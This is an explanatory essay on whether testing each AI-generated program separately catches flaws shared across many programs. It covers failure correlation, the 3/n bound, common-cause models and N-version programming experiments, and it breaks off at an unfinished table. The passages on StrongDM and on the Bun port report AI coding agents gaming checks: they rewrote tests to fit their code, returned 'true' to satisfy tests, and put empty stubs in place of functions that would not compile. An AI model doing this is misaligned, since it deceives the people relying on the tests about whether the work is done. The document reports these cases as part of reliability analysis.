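# Shared flaws in programs and designs made by one AI model, and whether testing each one separately is enough

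## How one AI model can put the same flaw into many artifacts

A shared flaw is a mistake that several programs or designs have in common, or a set of different mistakes that one event triggers at the same time. Shared flaws matter in AI-written software because one model can write more programs than the people who use them could read. Those people usually try each program for a while and keep it if it works. How well this protects them depends on how often the model repeats its mistakes and whether the trials can catch the repeated ones.

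Suppose a garden supply wholesaler asks one AI model for 100 small programs, including one that drafts invoices, one that plans delivery rounds, and one that decides which returned goods qualify for a refund. The model, together with its prompts and tools, is the *generator*. Each program is an *artifact*, a term that also covers designs and configurations. Nobody at the company reads the code. Instead, each program gets a *trial*. Throughout October 2026, it runs alongside the employee who used to do the job, and that employee compares its results with their own. All 100 programs pass, and the company puts them into full use in November.

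A program can pass its tests and still contain a mistake. Accountants often write a negative amount in parentheses, and the invoice program ignores parentheses, so a credit of (250.00) becomes a charge of 250.00. No supplier used that notation in October. The mistake is a *latent defect*, one that has not yet caused a failure, and the first credit note with parentheses is its *trigger*. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues call such a fault dormant until an "activation pattern" makes it active. They add that most of the faults that remain in large, complex software are elusive, because only a rare combination of internal state and outside requests activates them. A month of ordinary work may easily pass without such a combination.

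If 30 of the programs ignore parentheses, one supplier's file can make all 30 fail in the same way, which is called a *common-mode failure*. *Joint failure* is a looser term for any case where two or more artifacts fail on the same input or event, whatever the reason.

### Three ways to share a flaw

The simplest way for a model to spread a flaw is to copy code. It might write a short function for reading amounts of money and put it into 30 programs, perhaps with different variable names. Some teams copy on purpose. StrongDM's *Techniques*, a page on how that security software company builds with AI, recommends "Gene Transfusion", which means pointing coding agents (AI models that carry out programming work over many steps) at a working example in one codebase so that they reproduce it in another. The agents would copy any defect in the example too. Copied code is fairly easy to deal with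 once somebody has found the first case, since a text search will turn up most of the others.

A shared misreading is harder to find. The wholesaler accepts returns "within 30 days", meaning 30 days from delivery, but the model reads this as 30 days from the order. The refund program applies this misreading in a database query, the program that writes to customers in a template, and the program that forecasts stock in a formula. The three programs have no line in common, so a search for matching text finds nothing. The two readings also give the same answer for most orders. They differ when a customer returns something more than 30 days after ordering it but within 30 days of delivery, which is more likely when delivery is slow.

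In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports a real case in which one misreading put the same flaw into many functions. He was using dozens of instances of Anthropic's model Claude to translate his program from one programming language to another, and he told them to get all its parts to compile, that is, to make the code acceptable to the software that turns it into a runnable program. Claude took this as permission to replace the functions that would not compile with stubs, which are empty stand-ins. Sumner caught the problem because he was watching the output, and one change to the prompt stopped it within a few hours.

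The model that generates the artifacts can also write the prompts. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes an internal product of about a million lines of code, for which the company's coding agent, Codex, wrote even the first version of the file that instructs other agents. A mistake in such a file could affect everything those agents write afterward.

The last way is a common trigger for different defects. On the morning of the wholesaler's next leap day, 29 February 2028, the contract program adds one to the year to find a renewal date, gets 29 February 2029, which does not exist, and crashes. The stock program has a table in which February always has 28 days, so it rejects the day's deliveries as typing errors. The invoice program looks up the price on the same date a year earlier, finds none, and charges nothing. Somebody comparing the three programs would see three unrelated mistakes.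 Avižienis and colleagues distinguish related faults, which have a common cause, from independent ones, and note that independent faults can sometimes produce similar errors, especially when they are omissions. Here every program omits the leap day. This could be one habit of the generator or three accidents, but either way the company cannot trade that morning.

### Independence and correlation

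Two programs have *independent failures* if learning that one has failed leaves the chance of the other's failure where it was. If the news raises that chance, the failures are positively correlated. Take the invoice and delivery programs, and suppose each has a 10% chance of failing on the busiest day of spring. (The figure is invented and much too high for software that anyone would keep, but it makes the arithmetic easy.)

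| Outcome on the busiest day | Independent failures | Correlated failures |
|---|---|---|
| Both programs fail | 1% | 8% |
| Only the invoice program fails | 9% | 2% |
| Only the delivery program fails | 9% | 2% |
| Neither fails | 81% | 88% |

If the two programs fail independently, the chance that both fail is the product of their separate chances, 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. In the right-hand column, the programs share a flaw that heavy load tends to trigger, and the chance that both fail is 8%. Each program's own failure rate is still 10% in both columns. For the invoice program, that is 1 + 9 on the left and 8 + 2 on the right. But when the invoice program fails, the delivery program also fails 10% of the time on the left and 80% of the time on the right.

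Statisticians measure this with a correlation coefficient. If two programs each have a chance *p* of failing, the coefficient is (*P*(both fail) − *p*²) / (*p*(1 − *p*)). It is 0 for the left-hand column and (0.08 − 0.01) / 0.09, or about 0.78, for the right-hand column.

The correlated pair has an 88% chance of a day without any failure, compared with 81% for the independent pair. A manager who counted only days with a failure would therefore prefer the correlated pair.

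The gap between the columns grows with the number of programs. If each of the 100 programs has a 10% chance of failing that day, ten will fail on average, whatever the correlation. If the failures are independent, the number that fail will be between 4 and 16 about 97% of the time, and the company can put a few people back on their old jobs until evening. If all 100 share one flaw and always fail together, there is a 90% chance that none fail and a 10% chance that everything stops. Engineers who use N-version programming, in which several separately written programs for one specification vote on each answer, rely on failures being close to independent, as in the left-hand column.

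### The case for judging each artifact on its own

Someone who wants to deploy the 100 programs can reasonably reply that what matters to the company is what each program does. If the refund program gives the right refund across a wide enough range of cases, it doesn't matter whether it was written by a careful engineer, a careless one, or a machine that nobody understands. Reading the code would help less than people suppose, because readers miss mistakes too. Companies have for decades bought accounting packages based on what they do, without seeing the source code. The wholesaler can also run a trial, since an employee who knows refunds can judge the program's refunds without knowing how the model works.

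StrongDM has taken this position about as far as it can go. McCarthy (2026), who helped found the company's AI team, reports in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that the team's rules forbid humans to write or review code. StrongDM treats the code like the weights of a machine-learning model, as something opaque whose correctness can be inferred only from its external behaviour.

Ordinary tests failed the team early on because an agent could satisfy a narrow test with a function that always returns "true", or rewrite the test to suit the code. So the team turned to what McCarthy calls scenarios, which describe a user's whole task, and often stored them outside the codebase, much as researchers hold back data when they train a model. Instead of recording a pass or fail, they estimate what fraction of all the observed runs through the scenarios would satisfy the user. They also built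 working imitations of outside services such as Slack, Jira and Google Docs, against which they can run thousands of scenarios an hour, including failures that would be dangerous or impossible to stage on the real services. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that this approach inverts the way people assign responsibility for what software does, and that regulators are not ready for it. That is a serious worry about who answers for a failure, but it does not settle whether the testing works.

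Shared flaws give defenders of separate trials another argument, because a flaw in all 100 programs has 100 chances to appear before November. If its trigger is common, at least one of the 100 employees will probably run into it, and the company can then check the other 99 programs for it.

The argument weakens when the trials resemble one another. All 100 took place in October, so none included a leap day, a spring rush or a supplier who writes credits in parentheses. The 100 trials reveal little more about such triggers than one would. Each trial also covers only one program. Watching the invoice program helps an employee estimate its 10% chance of failure, but that figure is the same in both columns of the table. The wholesaler can therefore know the reliability of every program quite well and still not know whether to expect ten failures on a bad day or a hundred. It still has to work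 out what 100 separate passes show about the programs together, and what else it would have to do to find out.

### Programs that nobody has read in full

Very large programs made by one AI model went into general use in 2026, including Bun, a toolkit for running and testing JavaScript programs that has more than 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Sumner, used up to 64 instances of Claude at a time to translate Bun's 535,496 lines from a language called Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory-handling mistakes. (Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner works there.) After 11 days he merged a change that added just over a million lines.

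Sumner says in the same account that, to review a change of that size, he relied on a test suite with more than a million checks and on other instances of Claude, which saw only the new code and were told to find what was wrong with it. Two of them reviewed every line before it entered the project. Sumner checked that these reviewers were catching discrepancies, and he read "a lot of the code" himself alongside the original. The whole test suite passed on all six platforms before the merge.

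Even so, Bun's port from Zig to Rust introduced 19 known regressions, things that had worked before the port but no longer did. The team has fixed them all, and they show how a defect can stay hidden until a particular condition triggers it. In one, a step that updates a list of files was inside an assertion, a check that programmers add to catch their own errors. Zig runs that step in every version of the program, but Rust leaves it out of the released version, so the program worked for developers but could break for users. In another, text with an odd number of bytes crashed the whole process because the code expected pairs. In a third, a placeholder value cut the number of long file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that only large projects reached.

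According to Sumner, most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but means something different in each. A generator could repeat this kind of error wherever the same construction occurs, though Sumner gives only single examples and no count of repeats.

Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, criticized the reliance on tests in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026). He asked why the Zig version had so many bugs if the test suite was good enough to catch everything, and why anyone should trust the same suite with a million unreviewed lines. Kelley had long disliked Bun's engineering, and "unreviewed" ignores both the reviewing instances and Sumner's own reading. But he seems to be right that the suite was not enough, because it passed everywhere and 19 defects still got through. After the merge, the team also set up continuous fuzzing, which feeds a program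 vast numbers of generated inputs, and 100 billion runs of Bun's parsers led to about 15 more proposed fixes.

By then the new version was already in wide use. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had run on it since 17 June. Willison (2026), in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code and concluded that the new version was running on millions of devices. Bun (2026) announced the first stable release on 20 August. When so many users rely on one product, a situation engineers call a monoculture, a single hidden defect can reach all of them.

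GitHub also used AI agents to port the software that runs its Copilot coding agent to Rust. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, writes that the port, which came to 800,000 lines, would not have been affordable before agents. It took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests (batches of proposed changes), with automated tests and human review, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). Agents wrote most of the code and Toub's teammates reviewed the work, but a heading in Jovanović (2026), *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, reads "No Human Read All 800,000 Lines of Rust".

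This way of working is well suited to ports. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) points out that the old program acts as a specification, although agents miss its hidden behaviour. Bun and the Copilot runtime also each had professional engineers in charge and an extensive set of automated tests. The wholesaler has only one employee for each of its 100 programs, and the work has to be done in October.

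## Working out what a separate trial of each artifact bounds

Suppose the wholesaler's invoice program drafts 300 invoices in October and the employee who checks them finds no mistakes. The program's true failure rate might be zero, but it might also be one in a thousand, since a program with that rate would still draft 300 invoices without a mistake 74% of the time. The rate is very unlikely to be one in ten. The October result gives only an upper bound on the failure rate, and that bound depends on how many invoices were checked.

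### The 3/n rule

Let *p* be the chance that the program gets any one invoice wrong. If the invoices are independent of one another, the chance of *n* correct ones in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The ceiling is the value of *p* at which a perfect record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

In *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, Cook (2010) solves this by taking logarithms of both sides. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. For 300 invoices, the upper limit on *p* is 1%. (As a check, 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 4.9%.) A month without mistakes is therefore compatible with an average of three mistakes in later months of the same size.

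The refund and stock-forecasting programs passed their trials, as the invoice program did, but they had fewer cases, so their ceilings are much higher. The refund program decided only 60 returns in October, so its ceiling is 5%. The stock-forecasting program ran four times, which is too few for the approximation, and the exact equation gives a ceiling of 53%.

The 95% figure means that a program worse than the ceiling would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every test, as Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. It does not mean that this particular program has a 95% chance of being better than the ceiling. Calculating that chance requires some opinion about the program from before the trial.

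Such an opinion can matter a lot. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance that makes medical scans clearer. None of the first 167 patients has a serious reaction, so the ceiling is 3/167, or 1.8%. But the old agent caused serious reactions in only 0.15% of patients. Someone might have expected the new agent to be about as safe, and been 95% sure that its rate was below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, that person should be 95% sure that the rate is below 0.11% and put the next patient's risk at 0.022%.

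They also describe a case in which using the ceiling in a further calculation gave a misleading result. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening program for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. With the ceiling of 3/13,000 as the test's false-positive rate, the calculated chance that she had the disorder was 1.8%. With the average rate implied by the data and the opinions of medical experts, it was 5.3%. The wholesaler should likewise treat 1% as the worst rate that its trial doesn't rule out, not as a forecast.

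If the employee finds one mistake, the ceiling rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the trial needs about 473 invoices, with no second mistake, to bring it back to 1%. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that, under some cautious starting assumptions, no amount of failure-free running after a single failure is enough to demonstrate the required reliability. If somebody repairs the program, the earlier passes came from a version that the company no longer uses.

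### When 300 passes count for less

The rule applies to later months only if their invoices resemble October's. Suppose the program gets one credit in ten wrong and makes no other mistakes. If credits are 2% of October's invoices, its failure rate that month is 0.2%, and it has a 55% chance of a perfect trial. In spring, when customers return the plants that died over the winter, credits might rise to 20% of invoices, which would raise the failure rate to 2%. The 1% ceiling that held in October would then be too low, even though the program had not changed.

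The employee also has to notice the mistakes. If the employee catches only half of the wrong invoices, the ceiling doubles to 2%. Worse, the employee may make the same mistake as the program. If the refund program and the person checking it both count the 30 days from the order, increasing the number of passes from 60 to 60,000 would reveal nothing more about that mistake.

The easiest assumption to overlook is that the tests are independent. The 300 invoices might draw on files from only 12 suppliers. If the program always handles a given supplier's format correctly or always gets it wrong, the month's invoices amount to only 12 independent tests, and up to 22% of suppliers could have a format the program gets wrong.

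Salako and Zhao describe a series of tests with two numbers, the failure rate and the chance that one failure is immediately followed by another. If that chance is 1, a program either fails every test in the trial or passes every one. A program with a 1% failure rate then has a 99% chance of passing every test, whether the trial has 300 tests or 300 million.

They also worked out what a sceptical assessor could conclude, using a target of one failure in 10,000 demands, taken from the assessment of the protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station. If the tests are independent, reaching 99% confidence in that target takes between 10,000 and 100,000 tests without a failure. Their sceptic allows a 5% chance that the results are positively correlated and another 5% that they are negatively correlated. As more tests pass, the lowest confidence consistent with the sceptic's views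 rises to a peak and then falls toward zero.

The reason is that even a program that meets the target should eventually fail if the tests are independent, so a long enough perfect record begins to suggest that the tests are too easy or that the checker is missing failures. This result is a worst case. Salako and Zhao report preliminary signs that the problem is much smaller if the assessor allows some chance that the software has no faults.

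### Very low failure rates

A failure rate of 1% may be tolerable for invoices, which somebody can correct, but not for the controls of an aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that testing cannot establish the rates that such systems need. The two NASA researchers start from the usual requirement for life-critical systems, a chance of failure between one in 10 million and one in a billion on a mission of one to ten hours. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in ten hours would run for an average of 10 billion hours before it failed. Testers can shorten the wait by running many copies at once, but not by enough:

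| Copies on test | Expected time until the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure is too little evidence to conclude much. To support the required rate with 95% confidence under the 3/*n* rule, the 10,000 copies would have to run for about 342 years without a single failure. Butler and Finelli get the same figure for a test that waits for three failures.

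They also considered whether testers could fix each bug as it appeared and extrapolate from the improvement. They used data from six programs in an earlier experiment, and assumed a slow system that receives one input a minute and testing that runs 1,000 times faster than real use. Finding the last bug that had to be fixed would still take 19 to 66 years, depending on the program.

There is one exception, for systems that rarely receive input. Butler and Finelli work it out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a longer version of the argument. If a system receives ten inputs a second and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time is 1.14 million years. With the same time per test, it falls to 1.32 years at one input a day and 16 days at one input a month.

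Many of the wholesaler's programs are slow in this sense. The refund program decides two or three returns a day, and a computer could put thousands of old or invented returns through it in an hour, much as StrongDM does with its scenarios. But a person or another program must also check each answer, and Butler and Finelli point out that this often makes a test slower than real use.

Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can scientifically justify are "relatively modest". Bounding the failure rate at one in 1,000 takes 3,000 passes without a failure, and bounding it at one in a million takes 3 million. A modest level is enough for most office programs, so the argument against testing aircraft software this way is only a weak objection to the wholesaler's trials when each is considered separately.

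### Adding up 100 separate results

Suppose each of the 100 programs does one job and has a 1% chance of getting it wrong, the highest failure rate that 300 passes leave open. The average number of failures is then 100 × 0.01, or one, however correlated the failures are. If each program counts as 1 when it fails and 0 when it doesn't, its average count is its chance of failure, and the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. Separate trials therefore bound the average number of failures across the whole set, even when nothing is known about shared flaws.

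The confidence level needs a small correction because a program just above the ceiling has a 5% chance of passing its trial, so among 100 programs a few bad ones may well get through. To be 95% confident of catching every program above the ceiling, the company can divide the 5% by 100 and allow each bad program only a 0.05% chance of passing. This raises the ceiling from 3/*n* to 7.6/*n*, or about 2.5% for 300 passes each. The new ceiling also holds whatever the correlation between programs.

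The trials do not supply the chance of many failures on the same morning. With a 1% failure rate for each program, the chance that ten or more fail could be anything from zero to 10%. It would be 10% if the programs formed ten groups of ten, each group always failed together, and no two groups ever failed on the same morning. The table compares two simpler cases:

| Monday morning | Independent failures | One flaw common to all 100 |
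|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no program fails | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that ten or more fail | about 8 in 100 million | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | practically zero | 1% |

The flaw doesn't have to be in every program. Suppose 30 programs share a flaw that has a 1% chance of being triggered that morning, and the other 70 each have a 1% chance of failing independently. The average is still one failure, and the chance of ten or more is still about 1%.

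A partial correlation also makes the number of failures vary more. If every pair of programs has the same correlation coefficient *r*, the variance of the number of failures is 100 × 0.01 × 0.99 × (1 + 99*r*). Its square root, the standard deviation, measures how far the number typically is from its average. The standard deviation is about 1 if the failures are independent, 3.3 if *r* is only 0.1, and about 10 if all the programs fail together. With *r* at 0.1, any given pair of programs would fail together on about one morning in 900, which a month's trial would almost certainly miss. Reducing sharing, for example by spreading the work over several generators of equal quality, would change only how the failures cluster and leave the average at one failure.

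### When clustered failures cost more

If the total loss is just the sum of the losses from each failure, the wholesaler can ignore the clustering. At $100 per failure, the expected loss is $100 a morning in both columns. If the company pays an engineer a fixed fee on any morning with a failure, the shared flaw costs less, because it causes failures on 1% of mornings instead of 63%.

But losses often grow faster than the number of failures. An employee can do one failed program's job for the day, but if all the programs fail, the warehouse stops and customers go elsewhere. Suppose the loss grows with the square of the number of failures, so that one failure costs $100, two cost $400, and a hundred cost $1 million. The expected loss is then $199 a morning if the failures are independent and $10,000 if all the programs share one flaw.

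A limit on how many failures the company can handle at once has a similar effect. If the company can spare five people to take over from failed programs and the failures are independent, it runs short of people on about one morning in 1,900, usually because six programs have failed. With the shared flaw, all 100 programs fail together on one morning in 100, leaving 95 jobs with nobody to do them. A single correction may repair every program, at least if the model copied the same code into all of them, but the company still has to find that correction while all the programs are down.

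### Programs that back each other up

Correlation matters even more when one program backs up another. Suppose the wholesaler has two AI-written programs that monitor the temperature in a greenhouse, and either can raise the alarm before a frost.

Engineers face the same problem with spare pumps and valves. The beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, is perhaps their most common method, according to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. The model assumes that a fraction, β, of each unit's failures comes from a common cause that stops every unit at once, and that the rest affect that unit alone. If a unit's total failure rate is λ, the rate of common-cause failures is βλ and the rate of the others is (1 − β)λ.

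Say each frost alarm stops working, without any sign of it, at a rate of 0.02 a month, and an employee tests both on the first of every month. An alarm that has stopped has been out of action for half a month, on average, by the time the employee finds out, so each alarm is out of action 1% of the time. If either unit is enough on its own, Rausand and Lundteigen give the fraction of time for which both are out of action as approximately

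[(1 − β)λτ]² / 3 + βλτ / 2

where τ is the time between tests, here one month. The first term covers two separate failures between one test and the next, and the second covers the common cause. If β is zero, both alarms are out of action 0.013% of the time. If β is 5%, the two terms are 0.012% and 0.050%, and the total is more than four times as high. The common cause accounts for only a twentieth of each alarm's failures, but for four-fifths of the time without any alarm. If β is 50%, the total is 0.5%, so the second alarm has only halved the time without protection.

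Adding more alarms hardly helps, because in this model a common cause stops all of them. With β at 5%, a third alarm would lower the total from 0.062% to about 0.050%, and a fourth would make no visible difference.

β is hard to choose. The international safety standard IEC 61508 has a 37-question checklist that gives a β of 0.5% to 5% for the part of a safety system that makes the decisions, and 1% to 10% for sensors and final elements such as valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of the questions are ambiguous and that the scores seem arbitrary. They also list "same design" and "same software" among the factors that make units fail together. If the two alarms are identical copies of one program, β for programming mistakes is close to 1, because both contain the same mistakes. If one generator wrote them as different programs, β could be anywhere between 0 and 1. The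 company cannot determine β by testing each alarm separately, because those trials measure only λ.

Butler and Finelli show how wide the resulting uncertainty can be. In one example, three versions of a control program run once a second and vote, so the system fails only when at least two are wrong together. Each version is wrong once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, the system's chance of failing in an hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. Testing the versions side by side may not resolve this uncertainty either. In another example, joint failures occur once in 10 million hours on average, and testers would probably not see one in 100 years.

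### Triggers that cannot occur during the trial

More testing will eventually catch a trigger that is merely rare. If one invoice in 1,000 contains a credit in parentheses, a trial of 300 invoices has a 26% chance of including one, and a trial of 3,000 has a 95% chance.

A trial in October 2026, however, cannot include a leap day. A program whose only defect concerns 29 February is therefore as certain to pass as a program with no defects. Someone who thought before the trial that there was a 20% chance of a leap-day defect should still think so afterward. Pooling the passes from all 100 trials, which raises the total from 300 to 30,000, doesn't change this.

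Nuclear engineers have met the same problem in hardware. In a 1992 guide to common-cause failures, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes a component that worked in its tests but failed when the plant needed it. The component had a design error, and nobody had realized that the tests did not adequately simulate real conditions. According to the guide, if such an error is fatal, all components of the same design in a similar use will fail when they are needed at the same time.

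A low upper bound on each program's failure rate can be correct even if all the programs fail on the same day. A leap day comes once in 1,461 days, so a program that fails only on leap days fails on about 0.07% of days. If 100 programs share this flaw, each one fails on fewer than one day in 1,000, but all 100 would fail on 29 February 2028.

Butler and Finelli say that if the chance of failure changes over time, testers have to estimate it separately for each moment that matters, by putting the system into the state it would be in then. For the wholesaler, this would mean setting a program's clock to 29 February 2028 and running a day's work through the program.

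## Estimating how often separately written programs fail together

To find out whether two programs tend to fail together, the wholesaler would have to run both on the same inputs and compare the failures. Software engineers began doing this with human-written programs decades ago, because aircraft makers and railways had started to rely on several programs for a single job. The programmers in those experiments worked separately and never saw one another's code, but many still made the same mistakes.

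### The arithmetic of voting

Chen and Avižienis proposed N-version programming in a 1978 paper of that name. Several programmers write separate programs for the same task without talking to one another, and a voter, usually a small program itself, passes on the majority's answer. If the wholesaler had three refund programs, customers would get the right refund as long as at least two were correct.

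Suppose each program is wrong with probability *p*, and the failures are independent. The vote fails if at least two programs fail. There are three ways for exactly two to fail, each with probability *p*²(1 − *p*), and all three fail with probability *p*³. The total is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

If three programs are each wrong once in 1,000 times, their majority vote is wrong about three times in a million, more than 300 times less often. With five programs, the vote is wrong about once in 100 million times. By the 3/*n* rule, it would take 300 million passes to show that a single program was that good. But it takes only 3,000 passes to show that a program fails at most once in 1,000 times, so five ordinary programs and a voter seem to get around the limits of testing.

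On this basis, some people even suggested that companies could buy the programs by mail order from hobbyists, as Knight and Leveson mention in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. The paper also lists systems already in service. Two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by too much for too long. Around Gothenburg, Swedish State Railways turned the signals red whenever two programs disagreed.

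Avižienis acknowledged that the approach assumes people who work independently will rarely make errors that lead several programs to the same wrong decision. He called this assumption the approach's "fundamental conjecture".

### Twenty-seven programs for a missile interceptor

In 1986, Knight and Leveson published an experiment testing whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave the same specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The students were in graduate or final-year computer science classes, and their instructors told them not to discuss the project with one another. Each student wrote a Pascal program that reads simulated radar echoes, checks 15 geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile.

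The problem came from an aerospace company. Another research group had written a specification for it and found ambiguities while using the specification in an experiment. Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification to remove these ambiguities before their students saw it.

Each student got 15 sample inputs with the right answers and could make up more. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 randomly generated cases. Each program got a different 200, because a common set would have filtered out the same mistakes from all of them. The test was moderately strict. The worst program accepted failed on 0.97% of later inputs, and a program with that failure rate has about a 14% chance of passing 200 such cases.

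All 27 programs then ran on the same million random inputs, which took 15 computers, used intermittently, from May to September 1984. Knight and Leveson estimate that this corresponds to about 20 years of real use, since most radar scans contain nothing new. They compared each program's 241 results per input with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests in the earlier experiment, and counted any difference as a failure. This gave each program a *failure vector*, a list of its passes and failures over a common set of inputs.

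Taken one at a time, the programs were good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. The average failure rate was 0.07%. But on 1,255 of the million inputs, at least two programs failed together:

| Programs that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

If the programs had failed independently at the rates measured for each, about 126 inputs would have caused a joint failure. The actual number was ten times as high. The gap is much wider for inputs on which three or more programs failed. Under independence, the expected number of these is less than one, and there were 704. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 would have rejected independence with 99% confidence.

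Some pairs of programs failed together far more often than chance would predict. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and an Irvine program, written at a university on the other side of the country, failed on every one of them. The Irvine program failed only 936 times in a million, so chance alone would have produced about 0.3 joint failures.

Voting still helped. The counts imply that a single program failed on about 702 of the million inputs on average, while a vote among three randomly chosen programs would have failed on about 37, a 19-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one input in a million, an improvement of more than 600-fold. These figures are averages, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single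 programs.

### The mistakes the programmers shared

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the 27 programs, and about half involved more than one program. They describe two of the shared ones in detail.

In the first, four programmers compared the cosines of angles, although the specification asks for comparisons between the angles themselves. The two methods are equivalent in exact mathematics, but these programs compared numbers to a limited precision, so the methods gave different answers in borderline cases. Several programs can share a fault and still rarely fail together because of it. This one caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times.

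The second is about whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by computing the angle at one of the points. The points are in line if the angle is 180 degrees (that point is in the middle) or zero (that point is at one end). More than one programmer left out one of these cases. This caused 231 failures in one program and only 37 in another, because the surrounding code was different. But whenever the second program failed for this reason, the first did too.

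Knight and Leveson attributed the first mistake to a poor understanding of numerical analysis and the second to a poor understanding of geometry. Neither came from an unclear specification. Experience didn't seem to prevent such mistakes. The student with the most real-time programming experience, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program with several faults that also appeared in others' programs.

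They offer two explanations for the large proportion of shared faults. Some parts of a problem may be harder, so many people make mistakes there. Or people may also make many individual mistakes, but remove more of those during testing because a compiler or a simple test often catches them. If the second explanation is right, the wholesaler's trial would remove the less dangerous mistakes and leave the shared ones.

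### The critics and the reply

The result annoyed supporters of N-version programming, especially Avižienis and his former students Kelly, Lyu and Joseph. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson quote the critics' objections at length and answer them somewhat heatedly.

The critics mainly complained that the students hadn't done N-version programming properly. Avižienis called it a "casual programming process" and thought that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Joseph considered 200 acceptance cases far too few. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had already tested their own programs, and that the 200 cases only checked whether each program was fit for the experiment. They also noted that their programs failed less often than those in any of the critics' own experiments with published failure rates.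 In one of those experiments, by Kelly and Avižienis, the average program failed on 27% of inputs, although the inputs may have been chosen to be difficult.

The critics also cited a later experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) as contrary evidence. Six teams wrote a flight-control program in six languages, and of the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson reply that this is weak evidence of independence, because a voter compares the programs' answers, not their faults. Many of the joint failures in their own experiment came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in completely different parts of the program. The UCLA group had not published the analysis of joint failures needed for a comparison.

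The critics also thought that Knight and Leveson's problem was too small to leave programs much room to differ. Its specification was six pages long, compared with 64 for UCLA's. Knight and Leveson replied that the longer specification gave programmers less freedom because it spelled out algorithms and intermediate values. They added that programs of 500 and 1,300 lines are both tiny by industrial standards.

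Joseph raised a subtler objection. If two of three programs fail but give different wrong answers, the voter finds no majority and can raise an alarm, which is better than an undetected wrong answer. An alarm helps when there is something safe to do next. A railway signal can turn red, and the wholesaler can send a disputed refund to an employee. Knight and Leveson still count a missing majority as a failure, arguing that a system that must produce an answer has failed if it produces none. That seems right for an interceptor or an aircraft in flight.

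The reply is convincing on the central question, because none of the critics had tested independence and found that it held. It is less conclusive about professional programmers, because everyone in this dispute had used students, and Knight and Leveson could only suggest that professionals' mistakes might be even less random. But they concluded only that independence failed for the problem they studied, and that nobody should rely on it to justify the reliability of a critical system.

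### Why independent authors fail on the same inputs

A theory published a year earlier explains this result. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows that programs can fail together simply because some inputs are harder than others, even if their programmers have no influence on one another.

The difficulty of an input *x*, written *θ*(*x*), is the share of all possible programs for a specification that fail on *x*, with each program weighted by how likely the available programmers are to write it. If *θ*(*x*) is 0.3 for a refund request, a program written by one of these programmers has a 30% chance of getting that request wrong.

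Now pick two programs at random, independently of each other. On a given input *x*, each fails with probability *θ*(*x*), so both fail with probability *θ*(*x*)². So far the failures are independent. But nobody knows which input will come next, so the chance of a joint failure is the average of *θ*² over all inputs, weighted by how often each one occurs. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Rearranged, this gives

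*P*(both fail) = (mean of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

The first term is how often the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The second term can't be negative, and it is zero only if practically every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, joint failures are more common than they would be under independence.

The second term can be large. Suppose, for example, that 99% of inputs are easy and only 0.1% of programs fail on each of them, while the other 1% are hard and 30% of programs fail on each.

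| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
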